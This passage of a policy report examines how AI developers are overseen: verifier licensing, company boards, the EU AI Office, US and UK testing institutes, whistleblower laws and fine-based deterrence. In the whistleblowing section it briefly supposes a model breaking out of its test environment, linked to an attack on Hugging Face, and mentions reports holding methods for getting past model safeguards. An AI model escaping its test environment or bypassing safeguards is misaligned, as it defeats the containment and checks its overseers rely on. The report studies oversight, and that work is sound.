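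Under legal protection of the kind in SB 813, a certificate would help a developer defeat lawsuits even if the audit behind it was poor, and people harmed by a wrongly certified model might find it harder to win compensation. The changes tested in Gujarat would reduce verifiers' temptation to be lenient. A licensing agency could assign verifiers, pay them from a common fund and publish how often re-checks contradicted each one, but developers would then lose the freedom to choose a verifier, which was supposed to drive competition.

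The agency would also need to be willing to withdraw a licence, which is difficult when few organisations can do the work. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal left the United States with four large accounting firms. In 2005 federal prosecutors agreed not to take KPMG, one of the four, to trial over illegal tax shelters if it met certain conditions. Many observers attributed the decision partly to fear of losing another large firm. A government with only three or four licensed AI verifiers would face the same problem.

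## What do oversight bodies add, and when do they fail to act?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but only an oversight body with the authority to act on the report can stop a company from releasing it. Three kinds of body oversee AI developers: committees of a company's own board, regulators with legal powers, and public technical institutes, which test models and give advice. How much a body can achieve depends on what information it can get, what it can order, who appoints and funds it, and how many qualified staff it has.

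The table applies these four tests. The EU staff figure comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the UK figure from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the US figure from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn.

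| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Who appoints and pays it | Qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The company's safety assessments, and some outside evaluators' full findings | A delay to a release | The foundation that controls OpenAI | A few part-time directors |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | Changes to a model, or its withdrawal | The European Commission | 36 in the evaluation unit |
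| State offices in California, New York and Illinois | What the law makes developers report | Nothing about a model; New York's office can write rules on reporting | State governments, with fees from developers in New York and Illinois | Only California's office has started work |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers choose to share | Nothing | The UK government | About 90 technical staff in August 2025 |
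| CAISI | Models that developers choose to share | Nothing | The US Commerce Department | Less than a third of the UK institute's total staff |

### Boards inside the company

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, that AI should benefit humanity, and not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

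OpenAI's board had almost as much formal power as a board can have, but little information about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust, not worries about product safety, and that his conduct had not required it. On either account, the board's authority depended on people it didn't control. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that the crisis put at risk, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

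OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The committee's power is narrower than the old board's but easier to use, since delaying one model doesn't provoke a staff revolt the way dismissing a chief executive does. Its independence is less certain, because all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the new structure began. The committee also depends on management for most of its information, although Transluce will now report to it directly. The board committees promised in the White House accord could be just as dependent.

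### Regulators with legal powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists them as requesting information, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. Under the AI Act the office would normally use them in this order:

1. It asks the developer for documents.
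2. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the office can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or order it off the EU market.

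In the example of the skipped test, the AI Office could demand the test logs, but California's office could not. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

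The EU AI Office has a small staff for this work. Earlier in 2026 about 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Forkast puts the total at about 165 after hiring in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office's duties have also grown. It now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

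The American state offices mainly receive reports. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which has more relevant experience because it has long examined the banks and insurers it supervises. None of the three states' offices can order a developer to withdraw a model.

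### Public institutes without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, do similar work under similar limits. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's job as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

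CAISI and the UK institute differ greatly in resources. Transformer put CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times as much. Their results seem to differ too. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from CAISI. This evidence is imperfect because the companies chose which findings to mention, but neither had an obvious reason to credit only one institute.

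### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump set up a separate route for government testing in an executive order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They consult the White House and the Commerce Department.
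2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

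The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump cancelled its signing in May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). According to Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, companies can decline to take part in the program but can't decline the government's label (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*).

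The order doesn't set out what happens if the testers find a danger. It also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, or before it had finished testing, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. Just Security points out that a compulsory system would need a statutory basis, and that the order cites none.

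Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to both models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wide release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because every developer has seen what may happen to one that doesn't cooperate. When Trump signed the order, the White House had insisted that it was not overseeing all new models.

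### How oversight bodies fail

#### They know what the company tells them

The EU learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. 高 (2026) describes the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's directors in 2023 also learned important news from the internet.

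The AI Office got the power to demand documents a few weeks later, but it helps only once officials know what to ask for. Pre-release testing has a similar blind spot, as Apollo Research argued about tests of nearly finished models. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release.

#### They can't hire enough experts

Few people can test a frontier model, and AI companies also want to hire them. Transformer found that recruitment is harder still for the AI Office, which needs specialists who are European citizens and willing to move to Brussels. The US government's Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical talent, had brought in only ten people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The Brennan Center reports that CISA,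 which shares responsibility for the new cyber tests, has lost a third of its staff under the current administration.

An oversight body with too few experts depends more on the developer, because officials who can't repeat a test have to accept the developer's description of it. It also works more slowly. A unit of 36 people might examine one model thoroughly but would struggle to keep up with several developers that each release a new model every few months.

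#### Staff move between overseer and industry

Public oversight bodies often hire from the companies they oversee. Geoffrey Irving came to the UK institute from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, while Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI. People also move from government to AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, now works at OpenAI. He also advised Singer and colleagues on their study of California's law.

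Officials who hope for a job in industry may go easy on a future employer. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the hope of a job can also make officials stricter. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, those who left for law firms that defend clients against the commission had been more aggressive enforcers, perhaps to show off their skill.

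There is no comparable study of AI officials. The financial and patent evidence suggests that it matters whether a future employer rewards favours or expertise. A ban on hiring from industry would deprive oversight bodies of expertise in either case, since few people learn how frontier models work anywhere else. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have reviewed would do less harm.

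#### Political pressure

CAISI's recent history shows how vulnerable a small body is when no statute defines its role. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked, was part of the reason. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

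In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its model evaluations but allowed it to continue testing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Politicians from both parties objected. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to allow publication, and Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, demanded an explanation. But NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since posted assessments of Chinese models and draft guidance on testing. The public has seen no comparable reports on American models, whose developers are the ones with influence in Washington.

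CAISI has also moved closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to two White House advisers because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports fears that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, and hopes that the centre would gain prominence and money. These could both turn out to be right, because an adviser with access to the president has more influence but less freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

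#### Power without a trigger

A body may have the power to act but no rule for when to use it. OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive for any reason, so it had no agreed standard to cite when staff demanded one. The American government had the same problem in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that presidential advisers and business leaders had more effect on the outcome.

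Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions on Anthropic were a sound decision, a favour to a competitor, or a punishment for Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The restrictions may have been justified, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same.

The testing framework that the administration completed in August hasn't solved this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October. According to Axios, it leaves out open models, doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks that bring a model under review, and gives the review to various officials with no single office in charge. The NSA both sets the threshold for review and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier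 AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends that independent, federally funded research centres check the NSA's tests and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

The AI Office has clearer legal grounds for action, but even after a serious finding, the act permits it to intervene without requiring it to. A fixed trigger, like the one in Canada's scoring rules for automated decisions, would remove some of that discretion. But a trigger can become outdated, as some companies' own capability thresholds have. A reasonable compromise would be a trigger that requires the body to make a decision and publish its reasons by a certain date, without prescribing what that decision should be.

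### The case for bodies that advise but cannot command

Companies have reason to be more open with a tester that can't fine them. An engineer who reports a half-understood fault to a regulator may start an investigation, while reporting it to a technical institute may simply lead to a fix. An advisory body can also begin work before a legislature defines its powers, and can change its tests whenever models change. Its mistakes are easier to correct than a regulator's because it gives advice rather than orders.

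The UK institute is the best evidence for this view. It has no regulatory powers, yet developers let it test their models and act on what it finds. It has influence within government partly because Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

CAISI has just as little legal power but much less influence, so legal power can't explain the difference. More likely reasons are money, stable leadership and a government that wants to listen, all of which can disappear after an election. A developer that welcomes testers today can also turn them away when a finding threatens an important release, which is when their advice would matter most.

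Relying on advice is safer when another body has the power to act on it. An institute could test models and publish its findings, and a regulator with legal powers could decide how to respond. Developers might then be more guarded with the institute because the regulator could act on its findings, but they would also find those findings harder to ignore.

Congress is considering smaller changes. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private organisations to audit frontier developers. According to Transformer, the draft would require companies to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

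## What does whistleblowing reveal, and do the protections work?

Regulators and auditors depend heavily on what a company shows them, while employees may know what it left out. Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often employees expose what companies hide. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies became public between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent. Journalists, industry regulators and a wide mix of others exposed the rest.

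Employees may matter more for exposing safety problems at AI developers than for exposing financial fraud. Analysts and investors can spot fraud by studying a company's published accounts, but a frontier developer publishes nothing comparable about its safety testing.

### The parts of a protection

The engineer who knows about the skipped test needs satisfactory answers to five questions before a whistleblower law is much use:

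1. **Whom does it cover?** The engineer may be an employee, a contractor or someone who has already left.
2. **What may they report?** Some laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. Others also protect warnings of danger.
3. **To whom?** Most laws protect reports to a manager or a government agency. Few protect people who go to a journalist.
4. **How sure must they be?** The usual standard is reasonable belief. If another team had in fact run the test and stored the log elsewhere, the engineer would be wrong but still protected.
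5. **What is the remedy for retaliation?** A court might order the company to reinstate the engineer or pay lost wages. Much depends on which side has to prove why the company acted.

A single bad answer can defeat the rest. Double back pay is no help to a contractor if the law covers only employees.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower protections for private-sector workers in the United States mostly cover reports of illegal conduct. They suit fraud, which is already illegal, but suit AI less well because an engineer may see that a model is dangerous long before any law prohibits building it.

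Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate this with the July attack on Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government beforehand that a model could break out of its test environment. After the attack, the employee could have reported a possible computer crime, but that would have been too late to prevent it.

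#### OpenAI's exit agreements

The same problem lay behind the first proposals for AI whistleblower laws. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares already earned). The law offered little help, but press coverage of the agreements led OpenAI to release former employees from the promise. It said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

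In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
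- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill, which 22 groups have backed.

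### The laws and bills compared

The table compares four sets of rules that are in force or soon will be, along with Grassley's bill. All five use some version of the reasonable-belief standard. The California entries are based on the text of the clause published by FindLaw and on LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis that also covers the state's general whistleblower law.

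| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with the general law | "Covered employees" for dangers; all employees for breaches of law; no contractors | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; any breach of law | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues; for breaches, any government agency | Damages, court orders and legal fees; state penalty of up to $10,000 |
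| Illinois's SB 315 | "Covered employees" | The same dangers; breaches of the act | Attorney general, emergency management agency, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | None of its own; the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | Any breach of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay and legal fees; punitive damages in the worst cases |
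| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders and managers, and relatives at risk of retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | Internal channels, authorities and sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief, under each country's law |
| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and some colleagues | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

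#### Does SB 53 protect only warnings of catastrophe?

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, and also those who report a breach of SB 53 itself, however small the danger. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that it protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold. SB 53 also leaves in place California's general law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of any law, including SB 53. LawAI's examples of SB 53 breaches include a misleading public statement about risk, an unreported incident, and a company's failure to follow its own framework.

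The engineer in the example could therefore report the skipped test to the attorney general even if safety was not part of the job, but only if the company was a large frontier developer that had made a specific promise. If the company's framework was vague, the engineer would struggle to show that they reasonably believed the company had broken it.

The criticism does hold for dangers that involve no breach. Only covered employees may report those, and only if the danger reaches the act's threshold for catastrophic risk. An employee can hardly be expected to calculate whether it does. As LawAI points out, 49 foreseeable deaths would apparently not be enough, while New York's law covers serious harm to one person.

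It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone working on information security or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that courts may have to decide. An employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job and have no claim under this part of the law.

#### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied most of California's clause but left out its rules on legal fees, proof and court orders. The civil penalties in SB 315 don't cover retaliation, and the Illinois General Assembly stated that the act creates no private right to sue. An employee who faces retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader. Since January 2025 it has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no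 threshold of 50 victims. Illinois is therefore an exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York.

The RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower clause matters less than it seems, because New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and warnings about dangers that break no law. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors or most warnings of this kind. AI companies often use contractors to look for faults in models by attacking them, and these contractors may be the first to find a serious fault.

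#### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Like other laws tied to illegality, it protects only people who report breaches of the law. This limit matters less in practice because the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is much broader than anything in SB 53, so an employee who knows that the company is ignoring a serious danger can usually describe it as a likely breach. A general duty of care in US law, like the one in the Senate proposal, would widen whistleblower protection in the same way.

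The directive also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or when the authorities fail to act in time. This protection comes closest to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter. Neither the American laws in the table nor Grassley's bill expressly offers it.

#### Grassley's bill and the defence bill

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers AI generally, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. It bars employers from using contracts to waive workers' right to sue or to force disputes into private arbitration. That would address some of the pressure departing OpenAI staff faced. The act also covers warnings to members of Congress, who LawAI thinks may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

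The only breaches of law that the bill covers are federal ones, a gap that has received little attention. The engineer who reported a skipped test would be describing a breach of Californian law. To be protected, the engineer would also have to show that skipping the test left a substantial and specific danger without a proper response.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. The protections will take effect only if they stay in the final act, and U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions.

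### Proving retaliation

Few employers admit to punishing a whistleblower. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected some weeks earlier to a planned product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with those concerns. The executive denied discriminating against anyone. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which is right, and other employees may draw their own conclusions about the risk of speaking up.

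SB 53 gives employees some help in these disputes. The employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons, and must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether leaving it in place would discourage other employees from speaking up.

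Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies. The law's rules on proof and court orders partly answer that criticism. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is a hundredth of the maximum for violating a framework and too little to deter a large frontier developer. An employee who can afford to sue could cost the company far more.

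### Where the reports go

Large frontier developers in California must have an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation. It must also normally share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, but a director doesn't receive a report that accuses them. These quarterly reports could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023.

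LawAI notes that companies could probably work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them to try. An employee can also use the channel in good faith without strong enough grounds to qualify for protection. If the company identified and punished that employee, SB 53's own anti-retaliation clause would give them no claim.

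The EU AI Office opened an external whistleblowing channel at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says the channel is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. This helps because a first report often lacks the detail investigators need. Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but must give their names.

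In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) explains that the office wants reports of conduct during AI development that may break state or federal law, including data security and hacking laws. James did not name a company or investigation.

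Neither the Commission's description nor James's alert gives any figures on use, so there is no public basis for judging how well the two channels work. The response to a report may be a greater weakness than the channels themselves. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. An employee could therefore take the risk of making a protected report about such a danger, and officials might then find they had no power to act.

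### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied what makes people blow the whistle. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 items from interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave a range where the evidence was incomplete.

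| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation that did wrong | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. Many seem to have done so when their first report achieved nothing. At least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and better protection against dismissal would not have removed that doubt.

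The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence of whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used legal procedures that could have paid them. Motives are also hard to establish because whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case.

The findings also have limits because the sample includes only reports that became well known. It leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent, so it can't show which circumstances lead someone to speak. It can't give a reliable rate of retaliation either, since a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous. It probably also understates anonymous reporting, which appeared in only 13 per cent of cases, because an anonymous source makes a less memorable story.

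Dyck, Morse and Zingales selected cases by the fraud rather than the whistleblower's fame, so their evidence on retaliation is a useful comparison. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their job significantly changed. These were allegations, and employees who kept their names secret may have fared better. Still, two samples with different weaknesses both suggest that retaliation is common when employers know who reported them.

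### What legal protection can't fix

Few people know enough to report the most serious dangers. A company may limit knowledge of its most capable models to small teams, and an engineer who runs one test may never see how managers used the result. Small teams also make it easier to identify who made a report.

Whistleblowers in AI also have an unusual amount to lose. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares loses them on leaving, and a court may take years to award compensation. Beri and Baker add that AI research is a close-knit field, so a whistleblower may lose friends and future employers as well as a job. LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, but SB 53 doesn't protect a whistleblower's spouse from retaliation.

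For foreign workers, dismissal can mean leaving the country. People on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change their immigration status. Winning a lawsuit for reinstatement two years later is a poor remedy for someone who has already had to leave. Beri and Baker suggest offering international whistleblowers the special visas that the US government grants to some informants.

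Reports can also be mistaken. AI staff often disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, and one employee may see only part of the evidence. The reasonable-belief standard rightly protects honest errors, since people who had to be certain would report too late. The recipient must then sort sound warnings from unsound ones, which requires technical staff that most oversight bodies lack. When the recipient can do that, even a vague tip can help an auditor decide where to look.

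Some whistleblower reports contain secrets that could do damage if they spread, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards or details of how a company protects its weights. This is a good reason to direct people to secure government channels before the press. Federal law protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, so it may not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

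### Should governments pay for tips?

None of the five laws and bills in the table pays whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay them a share of the resulting fines, as the SEC does. Protection can at best restore what a whistleblower had before, and it often fails to do that, so a reward can help by making up for losses that courts won't compensate.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding whistleblowers brings out more information. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive part of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

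Rewards may also prevent misconduct. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the 2010 law that created the SEC's programme. The law applied to nearly all listed companies at once, which left few unaffected companies for comparison. But some states already paid people who exposed fraud against the state, including fraud against its pension funds. Companies in which those funds had invested already faced the risk of a paid tip, so the new law changed less for them. Berger and Lee estimated that the law reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies by 12 to 22 per cent relative to this group. The law also strengthened protection against retaliation, so rewards may not explain the whole reduction.

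Critics worry that paying whistleblowers attracts false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, though awards often come years after a tip, so the two figures don't give a success rate. More than 14,000 of the tips came from two people, according to the commission's annual report. Beri and Baker argue that the number of bad tips matters less than how often they succeed. If companies expected to be fined over false reports even when they obeyed the law, they would have less reason to obey it. Screening out false reports takes staff, and the SEC's whistleblower office has only about 30 to 50 people.

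Another objection is that payment may crowd out moral motives, which appeared in nearly all of the 30 cases. Experiments have produced conflicting results. Rewards could also tempt employees to bypass internal channels that might fix a problem faster, or to wait while the offence and the likely fine grow. The SEC reduces the first temptation by treating a tip as if it arrived on the date of the employee's internal report, provided the employee contacts the commission within 120 days of that report.

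The SEC's reward formula would work badly with today's AI laws. Even at the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, SB 53's maximum fine for a violation would bring a whistleblower only $300,000, while Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million. Beri and Baker favour a higher percentage for AI, but the reward has to stay below the fine, because otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a breach together and share the profit. Larger rewards would therefore require much larger fines.

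If awards are a percentage of the fine, whistleblowers also get nothing for warning about a lawful danger, because there is no fine. Governments could instead pay fixed awards from a fund to people whose warnings proved valuable. Officials would then have to decide which warnings deserved money without a court finding that anyone had broken the law. The best warnings would be hard to recognise, because no harm occurs if the company fixes the danger in time.

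## When do sanctions deter?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they would gain from an offence with the penalty they expect. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach if

*detection probability × penalty > gain from the breach*

The left side of the formula is the expected penalty. A company facing a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million fine would lose $5 million on average, so it has no financial reason to break the rule for a gain of less than that. The formula assumes that the company cares only about averages and that every detected breach leads to the penalty.

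### A $5 million shortcut

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gains $5 million by skipping its three-week test. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Even if California were certain to find out, a single fine would leave the company $4 million better off.

The EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. At that fine, the company would do better to run the $5 million test if its chance of being caught skipping it were more than about 1 in 120.

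| Penalty | Detection probability needed to deter a $5 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| $10 million | Above 50% |
| $60 million | Above 8.3% |
| $600 million | Above 0.83% |

California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York also cut its planned caps by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and a later one $30 million, but the limits are now $1 million and $3 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

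SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the maximum was 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. But the penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, so a developer might not have been penalised for skipping a test.

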